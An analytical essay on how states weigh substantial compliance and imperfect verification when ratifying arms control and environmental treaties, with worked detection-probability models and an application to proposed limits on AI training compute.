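# Substantial Compliance and Perfect Verification as Standards for Ratifying Arms Control, Environmental and AI Agreements

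## What does a state decide when it ratifies an agreement it cannot fully check?

When a state ratifies a treaty it has signed, it binds itself to the terms. Treaties on arms control and the environment usually require each party to give something up (missiles, nuclear tests, whale catches, emissions) in return for the same restraint from the others. A government knows what it is giving up but knows much less about what the others are doing, since they may build weapons behind fences, and their pollution may come from thousands of private firms. By ratifying, it accepts some risk that another party will break the rules and nobody will notice in time. Politicians and scholars have long disagreed about how much of that risk is reasonable. Some want full compliance and near-certain detection, while others accept a treaty that most parties mostly obey, with checks that catch the violations that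 matter. The same disagreement now arises over proposals to limit the computing power that developers use to train artificial intelligence.

### From signature to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. A signature can bind a state at once if the negotiators agree that it should. If they have agreed on ratification instead, signing only obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The state then decides whether to ratify, following its own constitutional procedure. If it decides to ratify, it exchanges documents of ratification with the other side or deposits its own with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's papers. The treaty may still not be in force, because most treaties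 set their own condition for that, such as a number of ratifications. If a treaty sets no condition, it enters into force only when every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound.

In the United States, the president ratifies treaties, but only with the Senate's consent. Rynearson, in an interview published by the Senate, called that consent necessary but not sufficient, since a president may still decline to ratify. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the steps. The president sends the treaty to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate. If the committee does not act, the treaty stays before it from one Congress to the next. The full Senate votes on a resolution of ratification rather than on the treaty itself, and the resolution needs two thirds of the senators present and voting.

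If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. Its supporters therefore need the votes of some senators who are lukewarm at best, and doubt that the other side will comply is a respectable reason for those senators to vote no. Conditions are much easier to pass, because a simple majority can attach a reservation or an understanding to the resolution of ratification, including one about verification.

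Delaying ratification usually delays a treaty's inspections too, a drawback that is easy to overlook. In *Verification*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Krass (1985) pointed to two signed but unratified US–Soviet treaties on nuclear explosions. They provided for exchanges of geological and seismic data and for observers at peaceful explosions. None of this could begin until the treaties were in force, so neither government could learn from it how well such checks worked.

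### How much compliance, and how much certainty

Monitoring is collecting information about what parties do, and verification is judging from that information whether they comply. Krass separated the two in his table of arms treaty provisions. The table lists monitoring techniques, from "national technical means" (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors) to unrestricted on-site inspection. Separate columns list the procedures for dealing with doubts, from a bare duty to consult to an international control organisation. A satellite photograph of a large shed, for example, comes from monitoring. Deciding whether the shed holds a missile, and whether the treaty forbids that kind of missile, takes judgement, and honest analysts can disagree.

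A state weighing ratification must decide how much compliance to require and how certain it needs to be of detecting violations. Under strict compliance, every party meets every obligation, and any lapse counts as a failure of the treaty. Substantial compliance allows some lapses, as long as the parties meet their obligations closely enough to serve the treaty's purpose. Perfect verification means certainty, or near certainty, of detecting any violation. The standards US administrations have announced, "adequate" verification in the 1970s and the supposedly stricter "effective" verification from the 1980s, are both less demanding.

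Ratification debates conflate two concerns. "We cannot verify this treaty" may mean that a small violation could go unnoticed, or that even a small violation would be intolerable. Evidence about better satellites addresses only the first concern.

The examples in the table come from *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), which argues for judging treaties by an "acceptable" level of compliance. The placement of each example is a rough judgement.

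| | Detection near certain | Detection less than certain |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict compliance** | New oil tankers must have separate ballast tanks. An inspector can see whether a ship has them, and a ship without them fails. | Parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty react severely to signs of a weapons programme, yet Iraq drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany for its own. |
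| **Substantial compliance** | Police can measure any driver's speed, and let most drivers go who are slightly over the limit. | Smugglers get some goods past customs, and parties to the convention on trade in endangered species ordinarily tolerate some lapses. |

The tanker rule replaced one that was much harder to check. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a ship could discharge with its ballast water, but nobody could reliably measure discharges at sea. Regulators repeatedly tightened the limits, with modest results. In 1978 they switched to an obligation that was easy to inspect, requiring new tankers to keep oil and ballast water in separate tanks. The requirement was costly for operators, but Chayes and Chayes put compliance with it at close to 100 per cent.

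How much compliance a state requires also affects how good its detection has to be. Frank Blackaby, then the institute's director, wrote in the preface to Krass's book that total certainty is unobtainable, so the useful question is what scale of evasion would matter militarily. Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 missiles, and inspectors have a 2 per cent chance of finding any one hidden missile. A state that insists on strict compliance needs them to find the first illegal missile, which they will miss 98 per cent of the time. If it would take a hundred extra missiles to shift the military balance, the inspectors have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of the hundred (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The true chance is probably lower, because this calculation assumes that each missile's chance of discovery is independent, and a state that has found one good hiding place will probably use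 it again.

Blackaby added that disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all. A politician who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always ask for more certainty, because no monitoring system can provide complete certainty.

### Obeyed quotas and vanishing whales

Even the term "compliance" is imprecise. In *Compliance with International Agreements*, Simmons (1998) uses the political scientist Oran Young's definition, under which a violation occurs when behaviour departs "significantly" from what the rule prescribes, so someone has to judge which departures are significant. Simmons adds that states often write agreements loosely enough to permit several readings, and that a party may try in good faith to comply and still fall short. She also distinguishes compliance from implementation, which is passing the domestic laws meant to bring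 compliance about, and from effectiveness, which is whether the agreement helps solve the problem it addresses, since parties can comply almost perfectly with a badly designed agreement and change very little.

Chayes and Chayes illustrate this with whaling. In their account, the members of the International Whaling Commission complied fully with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

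The official record shows slightly less than full compliance. The Commission set a yearly limit for the Antarctic factory fleets in "blue-whale units", where one unit was one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales. According to the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LIV* (1965), fifteen of the seasons between 1947–48 and 1963–64 had an agreed limit, and the reported catch exceeded it in nine of them. The largest excess was about 3.4 per cent, in 1959–60. The agreement therefore failed a strict standard in nine seasons but met almost any version of substantial compliance in every season.

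Meanwhile the whales were disappearing. The fleets took 8,865 blue whales in 1946–47 and 1,118 in 1961–62. In 1962–63 they caught only 11,306 of the 15,000 units they were allowed, partly because fewer ships sailed, but also because those ships were finding fewer whales. A catcher boat's average daily yield fell from more than 100 barrels of oil in the 1950s to 51 in 1963–64, although the boats had much stronger engines by then. Better enforcement of the quota would not have helped much, because the quota itself was too high. In 1966 the Commission adopted a policy of keeping the catch below what the fin and sei whale stocks could sustain. *International Whaling Statistics LXIV* (Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, 1969) gives the limit for 1968–69 as 3,200 units, a fifth of the 16,000 allowed two decades earlier.

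A serious complication is that these catch figures came from the whalers. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, used Soviet industry reports that stayed secret until after the Cold War to estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them to the Commission. In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks and reported 2,710. *What's the catch?*, a study of Japanese catch records, notes that nobody could verify any fleet's reports until the Commission introduced international observers in 1972. Even then, a single inspector could not be on deck around the clock.

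The textbook example is partly wrong, but it still holds for some species. Humpbacks in the southern oceans crashed largely because of illegal hunting, a failure of compliance that went unpunished for lack of verification. But fin whales made up most of the legal catch by the late 1950s, and the Soviet fleets, for unclear reasons, reported about 8,000 more of them in the Antarctic than they had killed. Hidden Soviet catches therefore cannot explain the fin whale's decline. Ivashchenko and Clapham themselves say that the catch limits were too high and that many populations were declining as a result.

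### What the law allows when a party falls short

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith once it is in force, and makes no allowance for small lapses. But Article 60 limits the remedy, letting other parties suspend or end a treaty only over a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Whether a breach is material depends on the importance of the provision rather than the size of the violation, so one forbidden warhead might well qualify even if a hundred late reports probably would not.

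In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate the treaty or to suspend all or part of it. If there are more parties, the others can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the violator. Where a breach by one party radically changes the position of every other party, as it may in disarmament, any of them may suspend its own obligations. A state invoking these rights must notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait three months for objections. Under Article 45, a state loses these rights if it knows of the breach and its conduct amounts to accepting it, so a government that decides to tolerate a violation has good reason to keep protesting.

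A state may also be able to withdraw from a treaty. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party can leave only where the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give twelve months' notice. Chayes and Chayes note that the US–Soviet arms agreements all had clauses permitting withdrawal on short notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject jeopardised a party's "supreme interests". For a state that fears undetected cheating, such a clause is more useful than Article 60 because the state can invoke it without establishing a breach.

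A state may stay in a treaty even when it has the right to leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a party's territory, facing outward, and the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Officials in the Reagan administration argued among themselves over whether to call it a material breach. They never seriously pursued withdrawal, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to eliminate the radar.

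"Substantial compliance" is an analyst's term for a standard that a government may use in deciding whether to join a treaty, or whether to stay in one that somebody has broken. The phrase appears in neither Article 26 nor Article 60, and arms treaties do not include it as a test. A party that has exceeded a limit cannot cite either article to claim that it came close enough.

### The same terms applied to computing power

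Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. A training run is the process of producing an AI model by computation on data. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which an agreement would require parties to declare a training run, submit it to monitoring or refrain from it. If a treaty prohibited any run above 10²⁶ operations, monitoring might mean counting chips and reading electricity meters at data centres, and verification would mean judging from that evidence whether anyone had made a forbidden run. The parties would comply by staying under the threshold. The treaty's effectiveness would depend on whether the threshold was in the right place, as it did with the whaling quotas. If developers learned to build dangerous systems with fewer operations, the treaty would not prevent them from doing so,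 even if every party complied.

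## Should a treaty be judged by full compliance or by an acceptable level of it?

Chayes and Chayes, two American lawyers, one of them a former Under Secretary of the Air Force, base their argument for accepting some violations on the assumption that states tend to keep the treaties they join. They concede that nobody can prove this, because nobody knows how to weigh compliance against violations. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The opposite assumption, that states keep their word only while it benefits them, is no easier to test. Chayes and Chayes choose theirs because they want to improve compliance, and the opposite assumption leads mainly to sanctions, which are expensive and which governments seldom use.

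They find the assumption plausible for fairly mundane reasons. Officials have little time, so they usually follow an existing rule instead of weighing its pros and cons again. No state has to join a treaty it dislikes, and long negotiations within and between governments tend to produce terms the parties can accept. Governments also feel some obligation to obey a treaty, and react angrily when others do not. On this view, if there had been no treaty, the United States would have made a limited response to a Soviet missile defence system, but the same system built in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have damaged relations in every area.

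### Why most lapses look forgivable

Chayes and Chayes think deliberate cheating on treaties is uncommon. They attribute most lapses in compliance to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take.

Both superpowers used ambiguity in their agreements. In the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while it worked on them, although it had promised not to use deliberate concealment against Soviet satellites. In the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, a Pentagon legal unit checked each test against internal rules and concluded that the equipment did not count as a "component" under the ABM Treaty. The rules were classified, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted the same reasoning from Moscow.

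A government's capacity to comply matters more in environmental treaties than in arms control. Any government can refrain from exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but one that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Poorer states often lack these, and many parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer failed to file required reports for that reason. Other promises take years to carry out. The START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons spread its cuts over seven years, so an early count of warheads would have been weak evidence of whether the parties meant to comply.

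Chayes and Chayes's last premise is that a treaty can survive a good deal of noncompliance. One party's lapse need not set off others, because a state that benefits on balance from its own compliance will keep complying even if others don't. They take this point from the economist Mancur Olson and conclude that other scholars have overestimated the problem of free-riding. The argument is convincing for a country whose sulphur emissions damage its own forests, but much less so for missile limits, because a state gives up missiles mainly to get the other side to do the same.

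### The speed limit and the tipping point

Chayes and Chayes conclude from these premises that parties should judge whether the overall level of compliance is acceptable, given what the treaty protects. They compare treaties with American interstate highways, where the average speed is perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit and most communities and police forces seem comfortable with that. The authorities need to keep speeding within bounds, which they can do without making every driver obey.

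Comparing treaty compliance to obeying speed limits has a weakness, because treaty partners have to do their own policing, whereas a police force can tighten enforcement when speeding becomes excessive. A driver who goes slightly too fast also gains no advantage over other drivers, but if treaty partners are military rivals, one side's excess may put the other in danger.

It is also unclear who decides what is acceptable. Economists would add enforcement until the last unit costs as much as the extra compliance is worth, but Chayes and Chayes think this is little use in practice because nobody can put numbers on the cost or the value. In their account, the acceptable level is set politically. It varies between treaties and over time, and it rises when a determined government or campaign group pushes for more. This is realistic, but it makes the standard hard to apply in advance, because a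 senator cannot use it to decide how to vote if "acceptable" means whatever the parties end up accepting.

Chayes and Chayes come closer to a usable test with their idea of a tipping point. They suggest that a treaty may survive scattered violations but collapse once defections reach a certain level, or once a major party commits an especially blatant violation. States that value the treaty should therefore press hardest for compliance when they sense that point is near. Chayes and Chayes offer this only as a plausible idea and do not estimate the tipping point for any treaty.

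They also concede that one would expect security treaties to demand strict compliance, because the more a state relies on what others do, the less deviation it can tolerate. Experience partly supports this. In the 1970s American pressure ended South Korean and Taiwanese programmes to build reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium for bombs. But US presidents also repeatedly reported alleged Soviet treaty violations to Congress, and the United States made no serious move to withdraw.

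### Krasnoyarsk and the ivory ban

One violation on those lists was the radar near Krasnoyarsk, which broke the ABM Treaty's rule on where early-warning radars could be placed. It was about 700 kilometres from the Mongolian border and pointed north-east across Siberia. Soviet officials claimed it tracked objects in space. The two governments argued about it for years, sometimes at the highest level, and Washington tied the issue to progress on further arms agreements. Both still kept to the treaty's main bargain, to forgo nationwide missile defences. Chayes and Chayes conclude that American leaders were willing to tolerate peripheral violations to preserve the treaty's central constraint.

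They also report that the Soviet Union had earlier placed radars of another type as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, arguably in breach of the same rule, and that the United States did not react. Some observers thought this silence contributed to the choice of Krasnoyarsk, which would mean that tolerating a minor lapse helped lead to a more serious one.

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) usually tolerates some non-compliance, but after elephant numbers in East Africa fell alarmingly in the 1980s, the parties voted to ban all commercial trade in ivory. Any party could lawfully exempt itself by entering a reservation, so the United States and a group of European countries set out to stop important traders from doing so. The United States hinted at trade sanctions against Japan, which also risked losing its bid to host the next conference. On the last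 day of the 1989 meeting, Japan announced that it would accept the ban. Hong Kong entered a reservation but did not renew it after six months. Five African states with effective elephant management programmes also entered reservations, but they agreed not to trade before the next conference and dropped their opposition in 1992.

Chayes and Chayes use the tipping point to explain the contrast. The radar was a flagrant violation on a matter of national security, but it left the basic bargain intact. Exempting a buyer as large as Japan would have left little of the ivory ban, so the ban was defended more energetically even though the interest at stake was much less vital.

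This explanation fits both cases, but only in hindsight. Beforehand, a cautious official might well have thought Krasnoyarsk the more dangerous case. Japan would also have broken no rule by entering a reservation, so the ivory case is more about who takes on an obligation than who obeys it. Neither case shows governments permanently accepting a violation. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty but kept demanding the radar's removal until the Soviet government agreed. It was lenient in its choice of remedy, which shows that a government can insist on full compliance without abandoning a treaty over a breach.

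The role of persuasion is doubtful too. Chayes and Chayes present Krasnoyarsk as a case in which sustained argument removed Soviet excuses until only admission or open defiance remained. But in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Antonia Chayes (2006) wrote that she had read the classified minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission, the US–Soviet body that handled such disputes, and found little cooperation and much finger-pointing during the Reagan years. The Soviet government may have yielded to the argument, but it may equally have wanted the new agreements that Washington was holding back, or have changed course as relations thawed.

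### Easy treaties and difficult ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with their treaties, usually without much enforcement, but deny that this shows enforcement to be unnecessary. They give the example of a school board member who supports cuts to music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play, just as states may comply because their treaties require little of them.

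States also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one that they expect the parties to break, so existing treaties are disproportionately easy to comply with. To allow for this, Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so it has to be estimated from their behaviour at the time of signing or from the trend before it. A treaty that promises a large cut in emissions is shallow if emissions were already falling fast.

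A model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent shows why a treaty's depth should matter. The countries agree to equal cuts, but each would prefer to cheat while the other cuts. Each country's original tariff was already its own best choice, so it loses very little by making a small cut and gains very little by cheating on one. Downs and colleagues use a quadratic formula near the starting point, in which the gain from cheating on an agreed cut of *x* is proportional to *x*², while the benefit of mutual cuts at first grows roughly in proportion to *x*. Doubling the depth of a shallow treaty therefore roughly doubles its value but quadruples the temptation to cheat.

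Deeper cuts therefore need harsher punishments. In their numerical example, the threat of suspending the treaty for two periods is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of ending it permanently protects a cut of no more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the values chosen, and the model assumes that the victim notices the cheating. The general relationship is still plausible wherever each side would gain by cheating while the other complies.

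Governments find it easy to obey a limit that accommodates their plans, and the Cold War record fits this fairly well. The first strategic arms agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number and let both sides add missiles on submarines. The second, SALT II, allowed a 40 per cent increase in land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 1985, and a rise of 50 to 70 per cent in nuclear weapons overall. Antonia Chayes herself later wrote that there had been few violations of the US–Soviet agreements despite their "shallow commitments".

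Three later treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. One eliminated ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range, another greatly reduced conventional forces in Europe, and START cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent. None had strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements without enforcement exist, but question whether these three were as deep as they looked, because the political system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. The Soviet Union itself, however, signed all three. Their worry about measuring depth is reasonable, but it also makes their theory hard to refute, since a defender can reclassify any deep treaty that survives without penalties as a shallow one.

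They are more persuasive about deliberate violations. They regard the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships, as the most ambitious arms control treaty ever drafted. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. Vague wording did cause some disputes, for instance over what counted as a fortification on Japan's Pacific islands, but neither vague wording nor a lack of capacity explains why the cruisers were larger than announced. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

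Two years later, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs questioned even the excuses for noncompliance that look innocent. Negotiators often leave a clause vague on purpose because they cannot agree on a precise one, and a state can later use that vagueness to excuse its conduct. A government's capacity to carry out a treaty depends partly on how much money and attention it gives the task. If other parties always respond to failure with technical assistance, they may teach governments that failure is not very serious.

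Trade rules are the best example of enforcement getting stronger as commitments deepen. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the losing party could block a ruling against it, and members used formal sanctions only once. When members made much deeper commitments in the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, they also removed that veto and made permission to retaliate almost automatic. Downs and colleagues argue that penalties helped even the rule requiring separate ballast tanks on oil tankers succeed, since ports could detain ships that lacked the required certificate.

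They say that technology, prices, domestic politics and new ideas have together done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A new invention, for example, can remove the reason to cheat. They limit their case for sanctions to situations where that reason remains, because they see little evidence that discussion and technical help will be enough there.

### Fifty environmental agreements

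Downs reported a rough statistical test of fifty multilateral environmental agreements, which he and two colleagues took from a United Nations register. All were in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration. Five mentioned responses too vague to classify, such as "appropriate action". The other ten specified sanctions, fines, enforcement through domestic law or a procedure for imposing penalties. The researchers scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and they judged it very unlikely to be due to chance.

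The deeper agreements therefore tended to have stronger provisions, as the theory predicts. The count also partly supports Chayes and Chayes, since most of the agreements had no penalties. Downs accepts this but objects to treating the rarity of punishment as evidence that punishment does not matter, because a threat that deters everyone never has to be carried out.

The correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it may seem. The researchers measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since an agreement was signed, using published accounts of its effects. Some of that change might have happened anyway, for example because a cheaper substitute came on the market. States that cared a great deal about a problem may also have changed their behaviour and written tougher treaties, without the penalties making much difference. At least 35 of the 50 agreements were at or near the bottom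 of the enforcement scale, so the result probably depends heavily on the few at the top. The sample contains no arms treaties, and the underlying study was a conference paper. Downs himself called the depth measure crude and recommended a healthy dose of scepticism.

The correlation also doesn't show whether states are right to want enforcement. The best test would compare deep treaties that have penalties with otherwise identical ones that don't. Too few deep treaties lack penalties for a proper comparison, though Downs points to a series of ambitious, weakly enforced fisheries agreements that states often broke.

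He used the same fifty agreements to examine the objection that penalties drive states away. Fourteen had begun with wide membership, soft commitments and little enforcement, and seven with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical agreement among the seven achieved significantly more cooperation, and their membership grew by an average of 308 per cent. Nearly a third of the fourteen appeared to have achieved nothing. However, seven agreements is a very small sample, and a treaty that starts with few members has plenty of room to grow.

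### Does signing change what a state does?

If states mostly join treaties that suit them, a good record of compliance may reflect the members' existing preferences more than the treaty's influence. Political scientists have tested this using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for ordinary transactions such as imports, a promise that a government short of foreign currency may badly want to break. The IMF neither rewards members directly for accepting the article nor punishes them for refusing, so any effect must have another cause. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that the cause was concern for reputation. She estimated that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than comparable non-signatories.

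von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same data, which covered up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. She compared this gap to the result of a drug trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. The two groups differed before the treatment began, so comparing them afterwards cannot show what it did.

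The timing supports von Stein's argument, because the share of states that restricted payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they signed. After she allowed for other measured differences, states within four years of signing behaved much like states that had already signed. The IMF encouraged members to remove their restrictions before signing, which helps explain this. Von Stein also adjusted for possible causes that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

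Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select willing states and constrain them. A government that wants to sign may remove its restrictions early to make sure it can comply, in which case the early change is partly an effect of the treaty. They also objected that von Stein's statistical model included a variable that predicted signature almost perfectly, which makes the estimates from such a model unreliable.

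They then ran her model twice, with and without the correction for unmeasured causes. The table gives the estimated reduction, in percentage points, in a state's chance of restricting payments, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Years since the state last restricted payments | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 (9.5 to 18.3) | 9.8 (5.9 to 14.2) |
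| 1 | 16.4 (2.6 to 30.8) | 12.9 (−3.5 to 28.5) |
| 2 | 2.3 (−4.2 to 9.3) | 1.2 (−5.7 to 8.8) |

The correction lowers the estimates by only a few points. Most of the difference between 27 points and about 13 comes from other choices, especially how each model accounts for the passage of time. Simmons and Hopkins are right about that, but the table does not fully support their case. With the correction, the estimate after one year is no longer clearly different from zero, and after two years hardly any effect remains.

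They preferred to match signatories with similar non-signatories before comparing them, which produced an effect close to the original estimate. But matching can only use measured characteristics, so it does not remove von Stein's worry about hidden commitment. The evidence probably supports a real effect of signing that is smaller than the raw gap suggests, though its size is still uncertain. This evidence may not carry over to arms control, because it concerns an economic rule whose violation puts no other country at a military disadvantage.

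### What each side would expect of rivals

Suppose two rivals are considering a deep treaty that would make each give up a weapon it would otherwise build. Chayes and Chayes would expect them to keep the central terms most of the time, test the vague ones, and accumulate complaints without withdrawing. They would also expect both sides to be strict about the core of the bargain. They might doubt that the rivals could start with such a treaty, because states that distrust each other's compliance often settle for looser terms and tighten them later. Their reassurance about scattered defections applies least well here, because a single defector is half of a two-party treaty's membership.

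Downs and colleagues would expect cheating unless each side could make the other lose at least as much as the other stood to gain by cheating. Rivals that could not do this would probably write a shallower treaty, or sign the deep one and break it, as the naval powers did. The obvious penalty between two rivals is to resume building the weapon, but that works only if the injured side can catch up before the cheater's lead becomes decisive.

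Von Stein's reasoning implies that if both rivals had already begun to slow down before they signed, the treaty might explain little of their good record afterwards. Simmons and Hopkins would also expect some early restraint, but would add that a signatory tries harder to resist when the temptation returns, because it has staked its reputation. Reputation is likely to restrain a state less when it thinks it can cheat in secret.

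Antonia Chayes suggests that a government can, without settling these disagreements, ask whether imperfect verification strengthens or weakens its security. She thought it clearly strengthened the security of the United States in 2006, because a country with overwhelming military power had much to gain from inspections and little to lose. A weaker state, or one that a single undetected violation could ruin, might apply the same test and refuse to ratify.

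## How likely must detection be to deter cheating?

In the simplest model, a government gets 0 from complying with a treaty, gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if its cheating is detected. If the probability of detection is *P*, cheating is worth (1 − *P*)*G* − *PL* on average, so the government can expect to gain by cheating only if *P* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 4 and *L* is 6, in any units, cheating has no expected gain once *P* reaches 0.4, so inspectors could miss more than half of all violations and still deter them. If *G* is 99 and *L* is 1, *P* has to reach 0.99, and even a 95 per cent chance of detection would leave the cheater ahead by 4 on average. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real treaty.

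The required *P* depends only on the ratio of *G* to *L*. A state needs near-perfect verification if its rival would gain an enormous advantage by cheating in secret or would lose almost nothing if caught. *P* has to reach only 0.5 if the injured side can make a cheater lose as much as the cheater hoped to gain, which is roughly what Downs and colleagues require of a deep treaty.

*P* is the easiest of the three quantities to estimate. Krass gives the example of underground nuclear tests, where engineers can work out from background noise and distance how likely a network of seismographs is to detect an explosion of a given size. Nobody can calculate how much a few small secret tests would benefit the cheater, or how much political harm being caught would do. Krass asks whether a test ban needs a 90 per cent chance of detection or whether 30 per cent would deter, and thinks the question has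 no objective answer. Under the model, 30 per cent is enough if the harm from being caught is two and a third times the benefit of success, while 90 per cent is necessary if the benefit is nine times the harm. Neither of the official US standards, "adequate" or "effective" verification, specifies a probability.

The model also assumes that detection comes early enough to take the gain away, which may not be true of a secret training run that lasts only weeks or months. And it describes only the cheater's decision, while a ratifying state that one violation could ruin may reasonably want *P* well above the threshold, in case its rival miscalculates.

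### Adding up weak checks

Several inspections can together reach the threshold even if no single one does. Suppose inspectors make six visits, each with a 0.3 probability of catching a violation. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 0.88. Two visits would be enough for a threshold of 0.4, but a threshold of 0.99 would take thirteen.

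Jerome Wiesner, soon to become President Kennedy's chief science adviser, used similar reasoning in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. He pointed out that inspectors looking for hidden missiles need to find only one, or at most a few, to expose a large secret force, so they can search a random sample of places.

These calculations, like the earlier one about hidden missiles, assume independence. Iraq shows that this assumption can fail badly. Dorn and Scott (2000) recount in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* that the International Atomic Energy Agency did not search undeclared sites, and Iraq acquired and stored some 400 tonnes of undeclared uranium. Extra visits to the declared sites would not have found it. Six inspections that share the same blind spot may be little more likely to detect cheating than one.

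Checks of different kinds are less likely to fail together. Wiesner accepted that inspectors would be uncertain about both warheads and missiles. He wanted separate controls on each, because a state that hid some warheads would still need a way to deliver them.

### What an alarm means

More inspections also produce more false alarms. If each of the six visits to a compliant state has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶, again assuming independence).

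If the prior chance of cheating is 10 per cent, a state will be cheating in 100 of every 1,000 cases. The inspections will raise an alarm in about 88 of those 100 cases, but also in about 238 of the 900 cases of compliance. Only about 27 per cent of alarms will therefore indicate real cheating.

The result depends heavily on the prior chance, which is largely a political judgement. The table shows the results of the same six inspections for three different prior chances.

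| Belief in cheating before the inspections | After at least one alarm | After six clean inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 27 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 77 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 97 per cent | 59 per cent |

An official who starts 90 per cent sure that the rival is cheating will still think cheating more likely than not after six clean inspections. Krass quotes a saying popular with American sceptics: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." He calls it a tautology, because it would be true whatever the Soviet Union did. No number of clean inspections can satisfy someone who reasons this way.

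False alarms can also weaken deterrence. If the other side punishes every alarm, a state that complies will sometimes suffer the penalty too, so it has less to lose by cheating. If *f* is the chance of a false alarm, the threshold rises from *G*/(*G* + *L*) to (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*). In the example where *G* is 4 and *L* is 6, a 26 per cent chance of a false alarm raises the necessary probability of detection from 0.4 to about 0.56.

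The usual remedy for false alarms is to investigate before punishing. Wiesner proposed photographing a country from high altitude and sending low-flying aircraft to look again at anything suspicious. Suppose the second look confirms 90 per cent of real violations and 10 per cent of false alarms. About 77 per cent of confirmed alarms are then real violations, but the overall chance of catching a violation falls from 88 to 79 per cent.

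O'Neill (1991) argued in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that better inspections do not always make alarms clearer. A more reliable system gives a state more reason to believe an alarm, but also more reason to doubt that its rival would dare to cheat. Suppose each of the six visits now catches a violation half the time and raises a false alarm only 2 per cent of the time. If the prior chance of cheating stayed at 10 per cent, an alarm would mean real cheating about 49 per cent of the time. If the improvement deterred most cheating and the prior fell to 2 per cent, the figure would be only about 15 per cent. Each alarm would be more doubtful than before, despite less cheating and fewer than half as many false alarms. On this argument, American officials who wanted unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance were wrong to make that their goal.

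O'Neill also objects to describing violations as simply "detected" or "not detected", because evidence comes in degrees. Someone has to decide how suspicious a tremor must look before it counts as a possible nuclear test. A lower threshold catches more tests but also flags more earthquakes. Krass thinks that watching for minor lapses inevitably raises the number of false alarms, which is a practical drawback of strict compliance.

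### Fifty hidden warheads

Cuts in weapons can make a given violation harder to deter. New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Fifty hidden warheads would be about 3 per cent of that limit, but half of a limit of 100.

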